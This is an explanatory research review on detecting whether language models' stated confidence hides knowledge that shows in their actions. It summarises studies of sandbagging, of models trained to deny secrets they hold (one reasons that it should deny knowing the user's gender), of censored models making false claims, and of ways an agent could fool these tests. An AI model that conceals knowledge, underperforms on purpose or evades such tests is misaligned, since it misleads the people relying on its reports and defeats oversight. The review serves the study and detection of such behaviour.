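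The near-zero figures for diabetes don't necessarily mean that the stated confidence reflected everything the models knew. Actions can reveal hidden information only if they vary, so a model that defers on every patient passes the sufficiency test whatever it knows. A later study by the same group found that these models almost always deferred in some settings.

Choices mostly shifted with belief as they should. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. In six, the data were compatible with no movement between some neighbouring groups. The remaining combination, Llama's fever diagnoses, clearly violated the condition. Diabetes again showed the least movement.

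Poor calibration does not explain the failures. The researchers recalibrated the reports to match the observed frequencies, and all 16 combinations still failed. This is expected because recalibration gives the same new number to every case that had the same old one, so it can't separate cases that the original reports didn't distinguish.

Checking only the models' probabilities would have missed much of this. Yamin and colleagues also ran a version of the expected-evidence consistency check, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on it.

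More recent models may leave out less. Smolin and Wilder ran a related test on nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. They measured how strongly decisions and outcomes still varied together at a given level of belief, relative to how common the outcome was. The average was below 5% for highly capable models, whereas the assistant with the 95–25 split would score 29%. However, they inferred the level of belief from all of a model's answers rather than using the probability it stated, so the result does not show that the models report their beliefs fully.

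### Decisions that the stated probability does not explain

If a model's actions don't follow from its stated probability, they may reflect better information or they may just be erratic. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that help to separate these possibilities. The researchers used the same four models and settings, and estimated from each model's choices how bad it seemed to consider a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. They then counted how many decisions were the best ones given the stated probability and these estimates. For comparison, they repeated the count using the models' own reports of how bad each result was, and again using decisions the models made after seeing their own stated probability in the prompt.

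| Model | Match, costs the model reported | Match, costs estimated from its choices | Match, own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

In the middle column, between 18% and 39% of decisions did not fit the stated probability, even with costs chosen to suit the model. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, a quarter of decisions did not fit, yet its actions improved the prediction of the diagnosis by only 4.9%. Many of its mismatches therefore probably came from erratic choices or shifting preferences rather than hidden knowledge. A supervisor who only counted mismatches would have overestimated how much the model was leaving out.

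The last column shows that the models could act on their stated probability when they could see it. Seeing it makes them more consistent, but it would spoil the sufficiency test, because an action based on the number the agent has just reported can't reveal anything that the number omits. Seeing a probability also made the models less willing to defer, so it changed their apparent preferences as well as their information. The supervisor should therefore ask for the report and the action in separate conversations, as both studies did.

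The wording of the question also affects how sufficient the reports are. When the researchers described the consequences of errors while asking for a probability, reports from three of the four models became less sufficient, DeepSeek R1's most of all, while Llama's improved slightly. It seems safer to ask how likely a claim is without mentioning what depends on it.

Models' reports of how bad each outcome would be are less trustworthy than their stated probabilities, although a supervisor might want to combine the two. Models' decisions matched these reports in as few as 24% of cases. This is a practical reason to prefer a test that doesn't require knowing what an agent values.

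### Misreports that pass

Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent whose reports and actions are both random passes the sufficiency test, because random actions predict nothing. The second condition helps detect such an agent, since its choices do not shift with its reports. A calibration check also exposes it, because the claims it rates at 90% will be true no more often than those it rates at 10%.

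A more serious gap is that both conditions miss consistent understatement. Suppose an assistant always reports 20 points less than its credence, so that 95% becomes 75% and 80% becomes 60%. Anyone who knew the rule could recover the credence from the report, so the assistant's actions add no information. Its actions also shift with its reports in the right direction. It therefore passes both conditions while understating its confidence on every item, although the count test easily catches it.

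An agent can also pass both the sufficiency test and the count test by not using what it knows. If the assistant with the 95–25 split added a backup to all 200 scripts, the total would still be 120 and its conduct would no longer separate the two groups. About 100 of the backups would be unnecessary, but an agent that expects scrutiny may accept the wasted effort. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deceive their tests. The supervisor can make deception harder by looking at several kinds of conduct, such as fallbacks, checks and the order of the agent's tasks, because the agent then has to disguise all of them.

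### Honest reports that fail

Rounding is the simplest innocent reason for a failure. An assistant that rounds to the nearest 10% says "60%" for any credence from 55% to 65%. If it adds a fallback whenever its credence is below 60%, its fallbacks reveal information that the rounded reports leave out. But the loss is small. If its credences are spread evenly over that range, the assistant is right 57.5% of the time with a fallback and 62.5% without one, and taking the fallbacks into account reduces the squared error in predicting whether it is right by about 0.3%. Even if every credence were at 55% or 65%, the gap would be at most 10 points.

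Language models often round much more coarsely than this. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that six models used only 15 to 28 values on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the three most common values made up 78 to 92% of each model's reports. If "60%" stood for anything from 40% to 80%, the gap between the two groups could be 20 points and the reduction in error about 4%, which is close to the averages for the stronger models in the medical study. But a split of 95 and 25 would require "60%" to cover everything from 25% to 95%. A model that defaults to one number might do this without intending to mislead, but readers could then learn almost nothing about its confidence from that number.

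Random error in the reports has a similar effect. The honest assistant described earlier has a credence of 60% on half of its servers and 80% on the other half, and its reports are always 10 points too high or too low, so it reports 70% for some servers of each kind. If it adds a fallback only when its credence is 60%, then among the servers where it reports 70%, it will be right on 60% of those with a fallback and 80% of those without one. Over all its servers, knowing which ones have fallbacks reduces the squared error by 2.4%.

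This is a realistic amount of error, since in the medical study a model's stated probability for the same patient typically varied by about 10 points between conversations. Noise and coarse rounding could therefore explain much of the 5% average for the stronger models, but are less likely to explain the 10 to 22% in heart disease. Averaging five reports on each item would more than halve the random error, and any failure that remained would be harder to dismiss as random error.

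Stakes that vary between items cause a bigger problem. Suppose an assistant sincerely has a credence of 60% on every server. It doesn't know that large servers are harder to judge, and it is right on 75% of the small ones but only 45% of the large ones. It adds a backup to every script for a large server because a failure there would do more harm. Its accuracy is therefore 30 points lower where it adds backups, and it fails the test by that margin, even though it chose the backups for the stakes alone and reported its credence truthfully.

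The proof requires fixed preferences, which rules out an agent whose preferences happen to follow the truth. Yamin and colleagues chose this assumption deliberately, because an outside observer can't distinguish such an agent from one that has information about the truth. But the same problem applies to their experiments. The models made the diagnoses without being told how bad a mistake would be, so they may have deferred more often for patients who had more to lose from one. If those patients were also harder to diagnose, deferral would predict the outcome without any hidden knowledge.

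A supervisor can deal with this by comparing only items with the same stakes. Better still, the supervisor can set the penalty for failure at random for each server and tell the assistant the penalty before it writes the script. The stakes are then unrelated to how hard the server is to judge. An honest assistant that follows the stated penalties will use more backups when the penalty is high, but its backups will no longer predict its errors.

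A failure that persists despite all these precautions shows that the agent acted on information missing from its report, but not why the information was missing. The agent may have withheld it, worked it out only when it came to act, or been unable to report it. Kumaran and colleagues describe both the confidence a model states and the probabilities it gives to its answers as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state, and a model can lose information in this way without any motive to hide it.

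## Knowledge that its holder cannot report

People often act on knowledge that they can't put into words. Native speakers of a language notice grammatical mistakes at once, but few can state the rules they apply. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, describes such people as lacking metaknowledge, because they know something without knowing that they know it. When they deny knowing it, they are sincere. Psychologists have developed ways to detect this condition, and supervisors of language models face much the same problem.

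### Two criteria from psychology

*Assumptions of Subjective Measures of Unconscious Mental States* (Dienes, 2004) sets out two criteria for unconscious knowledge. People meet one of them, the *guessing criterion*, if they perform above chance while saying that they are purely guessing. In an experiment by Cheesman and Merikle, participants briefly saw one of four colour words, followed by a mask that made the word hard to see. The researchers shortened the interval between word and mask until participants estimated that they were naming 25% of the words correctly, the rate expected from guessing. They were actually naming 66% correctly.

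People meet the *zero-correlation criterion* if they are no more confident about the items they get right than about the items they get wrong. Chan found this pattern in 1992 with an artificial grammar task, in which participants study letter strings that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules.

A person can meet either criterion without the other. Someone who reports 60% confidence on every item and is right 60% of the time meets only the zero-correlation criterion. On a yes-or-no test, someone who is right on 60% of the items they call guesses and 90% of the items they feel sure about meets only the guessing criterion.

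Neither criterion implies that the person is lying. Dienes distinguishes people who don't realise they know something from people who realise it but use the word "guess" loosely, for example to cover a weak hunch. The experimenter misreads the second group's reports, so it helps to define guessing precisely, as being no better than flipping a coin.

### Betting on one's own answers

People might also understate what they know because they are embarrassed or can't be bothered to explain. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, tried to rule this out by having participants bet a low or high amount of money, after each decision, that they were right. Participants who know they are right more than half the time earn the most, on average, by always betting high, so understating their knowledge reduces their earnings.

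One participant, known as GY, had *blindsight*. Because of brain damage, he reported seeing nothing in part of his visual field, yet he could often say correctly whether something was there. Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is* explains that he could bet either £1 or 50p on each answer. He was right 70% of the time, but Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* reports that he bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. He did bet high when he consciously saw the image. Always betting £1 at that accuracy would have earned him 40p per answer on average, while betting high about half the time, regardless of whether he was right, would have earned about 30p. If GY was only pretending not to see, he gave up about a quarter of his possible winnings.

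In the grammar task, participants classified 81% of the strings correctly. They bet high after 45% of their right answers and 32% of their wrong ones, so they were right on about 86% of their high bets and about 78% of their low ones. They had some sense of when they were right, but they bet low on many answers that were likely to win.

A third experiment used a card game with two profitable decks and two losing ones. Participants learned to favour the profitable decks, but usually turned over at least 30 cards from those decks before betting aggressively. When the researchers paused the game every tenth turn to ask participants what they knew about it, this delay disappeared. The questions seem to have made people aware of what they had learned. A supervisor who questions an assistant at length before giving it a task might similarly change how well the assistant can report its knowledge.

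### Why a low bet is ambiguous

Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, objected that bets reflect feelings about money as well as confidence. Their 13 participants briefly saw a string of letters, decided whether it was a word, and bet on their answer. The low bet was always 50p, while the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10. As the high bet grew, participants chose it less often after correct answers, although they remained just as good at recognising words. A model that included *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, explained their bets much better than one without it. On average, the fitted model gave losses 2.74 times the weight of gains.

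The threshold for acting is L/(1 + L). If we ignore the model's other features and set L at 2.74, a person should bet high only when at least 73% confident. GY was right 70% of the time, so he could have known exactly how accurate he was and still had reason to bet low.

Larger stakes also made some bets less informative. *Sensitivity* measures how well high bets separate right answers from wrong ones, and is zero when people bet high equally often after both. For the strings shown most briefly, sensitivity fell from 0.91 with a £1 bet to 0.50 with a £10 bet, which an experimenter could have mistaken for a loss of awareness.

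Clifford and colleagues likewise showed that a model using the same visual information for the answer and the bet could reproduce GY's behaviour. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, replies that GY used the information to answer well but not to bet well, which is hard to explain unless he was unaware of it. But loss aversion could also explain the poor betting.

Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, avoided the problem by letting students bet without risking a loss. In their version of the grammar task, 30 students classified each string, then tried to win a sweet by betting either on their answer or on a card drawn from a pair, one of which carried the prize. When they chose the card, their answers were still right 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Risk aversion had no detectable effect on these choices, whereas in a version with ordinary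 betting, more risk-averse students seemed less aware of what they knew.

This method works because both bets offer the same prize. A person should prefer to bet on an answer whenever their credence in it is higher than their chance of winning the lottery, however much they dislike losing. A supervisor could offer the database assistant a similar choice between being scored on its script and entering a lottery with an 80% chance of success. If the assistant reports 60% confidence but consistently chooses its script, its choices fit a credence above 80%, provided it understands the offer.

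The human evidence remains disputed, partly because selecting the trials that people call guesses can produce the selection error described earlier. *When does selecting out conscious trials create regression to the mean?* by Dienes also discusses this error. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* reports an informal survey in which 94% of respondents believed in subliminal perception, but 64% thought that nobody had convincingly shown that people can identify things they are unaware of seeing.

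Researchers can apply these methods to language models without assuming that the models are conscious. Dienes and Seth cite work showing that even simple learning programs can learn to bet well. A supervisor needs to know whether a model's reports contain the information that its actions use.

### How closely models' words follow their internal confidence

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. On the eight multiple-choice tasks, each model answered a question and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model internally gave to its chosen answer. The average correlation across questions was 0.135, a correlation at which one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

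When the researchers instead averaged both measures over each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. Stated confidence therefore gave some indication of how confident a model was on a whole set of questions, but very little of which individual answers it was sure of.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a *lossy channel* from the model's internal state to its words, which fits Kumaran and colleagues' view. An honest assistant can fail the sufficiency test because of this loss, just as it can because of coarse rounding.

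The correlation is weak partly because the numbers vary little. Models trained to follow instructions often had internal probabilities close to 1 and also reported high confidence, which left few differences to compare. Zhang and colleagues stress that internal probabilities are an imperfect measure of confidence because they can be badly calibrated too.

Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt made models report more confidence, but their reports then followed their internal probabilities less closely. Asking models to base their reports on those probabilities made no significant difference. The reports were still useful in one small experiment with another model, GPT-4.1 nano, which answered each question 16 times. The most common answer was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each answer by its stated confidence raised accuracy to 78.3%.

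Users more often see phrases such as "I think" than numbers. Yona and colleagues score how faithfully such wording reflects a model's internal confidence. They measure confidence as the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim, and the wording's *decisiveness* as a language model's estimate of the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average difference between the two. If an assistant names version 14 in six of ten conversations, a flat statement that the server runs version 14 has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6, while "about 60%" scores 1.

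To compare models, researchers give every level of internal confidence equal weight. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to internal confidence. A model that states everything flatly scores 0.5, because its score on each claim equals its internal confidence, which averages 0.5 across the scale. But a model that presented every claim as fifty-fifty would score 0.75, because its stated and internal confidence would differ by 0.25 on average. A model can therefore score well by hedging uniformly, even if it can't identify which of its answers are doubtful.

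Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether unprompted hedges warn of mistakes. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one that left out what it was about. The models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2% of the time. Hedging therefore signalled a higher risk of error, but the models rarely hedged, and 75.3% of their wrong answers contained no hedge. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, a reader going by the wording would identify the wrong one only 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

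When a question lacked essential information, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Otherwise they answered, and only 27 of those 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. In a migration document, "This plan assumes version 14" would be such a statement.

### Understatement and trained caution

Most mismatches in these studies are overconfidence. If an assistant is right much more often than its stated confidence implies, overconfidence doesn't explain the gap, so a supervisor has good reason to investigate. However, training can also make a model sound less certain than it is.

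Yona and colleagues explain how training can cause this. Developers teach models to express doubt by training them on examples, some of which answer a question with "I don't know." Those examples stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes. If the model knows the answer to one of those questions, it learns to profess a doubt it doesn't have. Yona and colleagues also warn that training a model to refuse questions about obscure facts often makes it evasive about well-known ones.

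Understatement does occur in current models. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. The table shows four models before any special training:

| Model | Right overall | Said it knew | Right when it said it knew | Right when it said it didn't | Sensitivity |
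|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 93% | 88% | 54% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 93% | 77% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 96% | 82% | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% | 19% | 48% | 46% | 0.04 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 82% of the questions it said it couldn't answer. This could happen without the model hiding its knowledge, though a supervisor who saw only this figure might suspect otherwise. The researchers asked for a yes or no, and a model that says yes only when it is at least 90% sure could honestly say no to questions it gets right 82% of the time.

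Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, said it did not know the answers to about four-fifths of the questions. It answered 46% of those correctly, compared with 48% of the ones it said it knew. It therefore nearly meets the zero-correlation criterion and, because blind guesses at trivia questions are rarely right, the guessing criterion too. A small model has no obvious reason to hide its knowledge of trivia, so poor self-knowledge is a much more plausible explanation than concealment.

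Sensitivity helps to separate poor self-knowledge from caution. Park and colleagues calculate it as

sensitivity = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers it said it knew) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers it said it knew),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a bell curve. The table implies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it knew 84.4% of the answers it got right and 52.5% of those it got wrong. The formula then gives 1.01 − 0.06 = 0.95. For Gemma, the shares were 19.8% and 18.6%, so its claims to know were almost useless.

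General caution makes a model say "I know" less often, whether it is right or wrong. This can leave sensitivity unchanged, whereas poor self-knowledge lowers it. A cautious model can therefore understate its knowledge considerably and still claim knowledge much more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Asking it for a probability, or letting it choose between betting on its own answer and entering a lottery, may reveal confidence that it doesn't usually express.

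### Signs of poor self-knowledge

If an assistant understates its confidence because it can't tell what it knows, it should also do so on harmless topics. For example, if it reports 60% confidence on questions about database versions but is right 75% of the time, it should show a similar gap on comparable questions about films or geography. The comparison needs many questions, because even with 200 independent ones on each topic, the margin of error for the difference between two 15-point gaps is about 8.5 points, and smaller differences could easily be luck.

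Trained caution complicates this comparison because it can vary by topic. A model trained to be especially careful about medicine may understate its medical knowledge but report its knowledge of films accurately. A supervisor should therefore check whether the model also understates its knowledge on harmless medical questions before treating the difference between topics as suspicious.

A gap caused by poor self-knowledge also shouldn't depend on whether it benefits the assistant. The supervisor can check this by asking equivalent questions in two settings, one where admitting knowledge would help the assistant finish its task and one where it would get in the way. If the gap is about the same in both, it probably doesn't serve a purpose, or at least not one that the settings changed.

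A third sign is that the gap shrinks when developers train the model to report what it knows. Park and colleagues tried such training on five open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They repeatedly made slightly altered copies of a model, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the copies that scored best. Each copy answered trivia questions and, in separate conversations, said whether it knew the answers:

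| Answer | Said it knew | Said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 points | 1 point |
| Wrong | 0 points | 1 point |

The researchers gave a point for a right answer the model had said it didn't know, so answering wrongly on purpose never earned more. If they had rewarded only agreement between the two replies, a model could have earned full marks by claiming to know nothing and answering everything wrongly.

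Sensitivity ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 afterwards. Gemma's rose from 0.04 to 0.92. After training, Gemma reported knowing the answers to 53% of the questions, and it was right on 72% of those and 37% of the rest. Claiming knowledge more often across all questions wouldn't have produced this difference.

The improvement carried over to a prompt the researchers hadn't used in training, which told models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know an answer. One model, Qwen2.5 3B, raised the share of questions it handled correctly from 60% to 78%, either by giving the right answer or by replying "I don't know" when it would have been wrong.

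Park and colleagues also checked whether the models were just recognising familiar subjects. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about fictional events, which it could not have seen before, and then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia only. Its accuracy on the fictional questions stayed at about 51%, but its sensitivity on them rose from 0.20 to 0.65, meaning it had become better at telling which of the new facts it knew. But its yes-or-no reports matched its accuracy slightly less often overall, at 49% compared with 54%, so its general tendency to claim knowledge was still poorly calibrated.

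To diagnose the gap using this kind of transfer, a supervisor could train an assistant on harmless questions and then measure the gap on the topic of concern. If the gap shrinks there too, poor self-knowledge becomes a more likely explanation. However, the training might also change a model that had been holding back, because the scoring gives an extra point for admitting to a right answer. If the gap closes on every harmless topic but persists on the topic of concern, poor self-knowledge becomes less likely, though topic-specific caution could still be responsible.

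A gap that training narrows but doesn't close proves little. After training, the five models were still right on 28 to 37% of the questions they said they couldn't answer. The experiment also tested only recall of short facts. Park and colleagues point out that an agent using tools must judge what it can do as well as what it knows, and training on trivia may not improve an assistant's judgement of whether its migration script will work.

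## Deliberate concealment and how it is told apart from ignorance

An assistant that conceals something could have given a more complete report, whereas one with poor self-knowledge could not. Suppose the database assistant has read the version number in a configuration file but reports only 60% confidence. This is concealment if the assistant could have stated what it read and gave the low figure either for a purpose, such as avoiding a stricter review, or because of a policy learned in training, such as never admitting to having read configuration files. An open refusal, such as "I'm not allowed to discuss server versions", withholds the same information without understating anything.

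To conceal information, the assistant must also have had it when it made the report. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a game in which a user tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model can give different answers in games that were identical up to that question. It can't have settled on different numbers beforehand in those games, so a model that answers 7 wasn't necessarily hiding a 7. Likewise, a script for version 14 doesn't show that the assistant had settled on version 14 when it said it was unsure.

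### Whether a model that denies a fact intends to hide it

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intention. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information. *AI Deception* (2025) leaves intention out and counts a system as deceptive if its signals regularly cause false beliefs that lead people to act in its favour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defines an algorithm as deceptive if it leads someone to accept a false claim but does not itself operate as though the claim were true, a definition that suits the database case well.

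Intention is hard to establish because very different processes can produce the same denial. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare three animals. A stick insect fools predators with its shape and cannot stop doing so. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. A human poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is more like the dog than the poker player.

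One suggested test is to change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining at an openly sceptical owner is probably following a habit. Similarly, a supervisor could tell the database assistant that the engineer can see which files it has opened. An assistant with a fixed habit would still say 60%, whereas one that understates its confidence only when nobody can find out would give a higher figure.

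Shkolnikov proposes a related test, starting from a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the program trades and denies it, although it doesn't choose the denial for its effect. The test compares false denials with false confessions. Suppose a model denies 40% of the trades it made and confesses to 40% of those it didn't make. Its reports are unreliable, but the errors don't favour it. If it denies 40% and falsely confesses to only 2%, the advantage of misleading someone probably plays a part. Shkolnikov would compare the probabilities the model gives to the two answers, because random sampling can produce a falsehood to which the model gave a low probability.

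A model that counts as a deceiver under this test may not have devised the strategy itself. Someone who reads out a misleading script deceives the listener, but whoever wrote the script devised the deception. A model's strategy can similarly come from its training data or instructions.

For many purposes a supervisor doesn't need to know whether an assistant schemed or followed a habit, because an engineer who relies on a false 60% is equally misled either way. A behavioural definition of concealment requires only that the assistant can report the information in some conditions and fails to report it in others, in a pattern that hides it. Shkolnikov accepts such definitions for classifying risks but not for explaining why a model misled someone, and that explanation helps predict what the model will do next. A habit tied to one cue should appear mainly with that cue, while a model that responds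 to what its supervisor believes may find new ways to hide things when the supervisor changes the test.

### Forced-choice tests for feigned loss

Examiners can sometimes detect a false claim of memory loss, blindness or deafness from the person's answers alone. In a *forced-choice test*, the examiner asks a series of questions with two possible answers each and requires a guess whenever the person doesn't know. Someone with a real loss should be right about half the time. A score well below half is evidence of a false claim, because the person would have to know the right answers to avoid them so often.

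A guesser gets 25 of 50 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The probability of getting 15 or fewer right is about 0.3%. The probability of 18 or fewer is about 3%, so an examiner who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation would set the cutoff at 18.

The test needs more questions when each has more options, because a guesser is then wrong more often. With two options, a guesser has a less than 5% chance of getting five questions all wrong. Getting the chance below 5% takes 11 questions with four options, such as the four database versions, and 29 with ten options.

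A score below chance doesn't always mean that the person is pretending. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, recommend the method for hearing tests but warn that systematic errors by the listener, the examiner or the equipment can also produce such scores. For example, a listener who confuses two response buttons will be wrong almost every time.

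People who feign a loss can also anticipate how a forced choice test detects them. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in earlier experiments about 40% of feigners avoided the right answers, while 45 to 50% mixed right and wrong answers to imitate guessing. The usual test therefore caught only 40 to 60% of feigners, though it cleared about 95% of people who were not pretending.

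Orthey and colleagues looked for ways to catch people who imitate guessing. They asked students to feign red-green colour blindness and analysed the 73 who said they had deliberately mixed their answers. In each of 100 trials, a student saw a red and a green square and had to click the green one. The researchers compared the students' results with those of 10,000 simulated guessers. For the 37 students who saw ordinary squares, the total score was almost useless for telling feigners from guessers. Given a random feigner and a random guesser, it would identify the feigner 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

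Counting how often a student switched between right and wrong answers worked better, at 69%. People who invent a random sequence switch about 60% of the time, while real guessing produces a switch 50% of the time. Over 100 trials that is about 59 switches instead of 49.5, a difference of two standard deviations. Over 25 trials the difference would be only one standard deviation, so the method needs a long test.

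The other 36 students saw squares that varied in transparency. Fading makes no difference to someone who sees red and green as the same grey, but a feigner may assume that faint squares should be harder and change the mix of answers accordingly. A measure of the link between transparency and answers picked out the feigner 70% of the time. The link was statistically significant for ten of the 36 students (28%), compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. A significant link is therefore about 5.6 times as likely from a feigner of this kind as from a guesser, enough to raise a 5% suspicion of feigning to 23%. The link ran in one direction for six of the ten and in the other for four, so an examiner has to look for a bias in either direction. With these squares, counting switches no longer gave a clear result.

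### Forced-choice tests on language models

Evaluators worry that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, a behavior called *sandbagging*. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the forced-choice method on three small open models, instructing them to underperform on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics). All 12 combinations of model and subject scored above the 10% expected from guessing, with the lowest at 15.6%.

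Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. They could avoid right answers, since their scores fell to as low as 2.4% and 3.0% when they were told to pick the option least likely to be correct. Llama 3 8B did follow the instruction to underperform, but it mostly chose options in the middle of the list, regardless of where the right answer was.

In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options. Llama still chose the fifth option about half the time. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was fifth and 4.3% when the right answer was first, compared with 38.0% overall when it answered honestly. Without shuffling, an evaluator whose answer key happened to put most right answers first would have found a score well below chance and wrongly concluded that Llama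 was identifying the right answers and avoiding them.

A score above chance therefore doesn't prove that a model tried to answer correctly, since Llama scored 21.7% overall while doing badly on purpose. In this experiment, the shift in the answer positions it chose was a better sign of sandbagging than its score. However, this shift appeared in one small model under one explicit instruction, and a more capable model could spread its wrong answers evenly.

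### Models trained to keep secrets

Researchers can study concealment more directly by building models that hide a known fact. Cywiński and colleagues, for example, trained a model to tailor its advice to the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. They also built two other kinds of model.

One kind of model plays a guessing game, which it learned from 300 conversations in which it gave hints about a secret word such as "gold". The word appeared nowhere in the training text, so the model had to infer it from the hints. When asked for a hint about any word it liked, the trained model hinted at the secret word about as well as a model that had the word in its instructions. Another kind of model receives an ordinary request together with a coded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, and follows both without revealing what the code means.

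Auditors, which were smaller language models, could often recover the secrets, though less often in the guessing game. If a model can put its secret into words under some conditions, its denial isn't simply a failure of self-knowledge.

Models trained to hide things may not believe what they deny. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false when making it. They reviewed seven families of these models and found limited evidence of the supposed beliefs in most of them. A model may have learned only to give certain replies to certain questions. They also tested earlier models trained to hide an assumed gender on tasks unlike those in training. The assumed gender carried over much less well in these models than in new ones they built.

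Their 13 new models reason in writing before they answer. One of them, asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine verb ending. Asked whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny knowing, then replies that it has no such information. Another model underperforms in mathematics when the question is in English. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reuses some of these models, describes this one as answering the same questions correctly in Spanish and denying that it underperforms. The Spanish answers show that it isn't ignorant of the mathematics.

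Cooney and colleagues then tested several lie detectors using *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used a model's internal activity or its answer probabilities typically scored 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie, but they scored 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the secret. They acknowledge that this is circular, since nobody can confirm that a model is lying without some way of detecting the lie.

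Concealment may also leave no trace in what a model writes about other subjects. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) had models hide their knowledge of a topic, such as athletes or wars, then write short stories on unrelated themes. They trained classifiers to tell these stories from those of honest models. When models were further trained to conceal their knowledge, the classifiers were right about 98% of the time, probably because the training had made the writing more repetitive and less fluent. When models were instructed to conceal it in the prompt, the classifiers were less accurate. Their accuracy fell as model size increased, and was no better than chance for models with more than 70 billion parameters.

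### Censored models

All these researchers created the concealment they then tried to detect. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies concealment that nobody created for research. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about these topics, the models often refuse, change the subject or make false claims, but they occasionally answer correctly.

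The researchers wrote 90 test questions on such subjects and compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of an uncensored model. They worked mainly with two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and asked each question ten times. A fact counted as revealed if a model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts at first and 73% after training that encouraged honesty in general. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the training could not have taught the model the missing facts.

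When the researchers presented a model's own answers as another model's, the model also identified the false ones almost as well as the uncensored model did. Direct confessions were less reliable, and the smaller model admitted to inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

This is strong evidence that the models withheld information they could have reported. Their behaviour fits the behavioural definition of concealment, because the false answers follow a learned policy and keep particular facts from the user. The purpose seems to belong to the people who shaped the models' training, and the results can be explained without giving the models a purpose of their own. The honesty training may have worked partly by disrupting the censorship, since training on ordinary chat data unrelated to honesty also made answers more truthful.

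DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B behaved similarly. All three scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on the sensitive questions and revealed many more facts when the researchers changed how they asked.

### Looking inside a model for recognition

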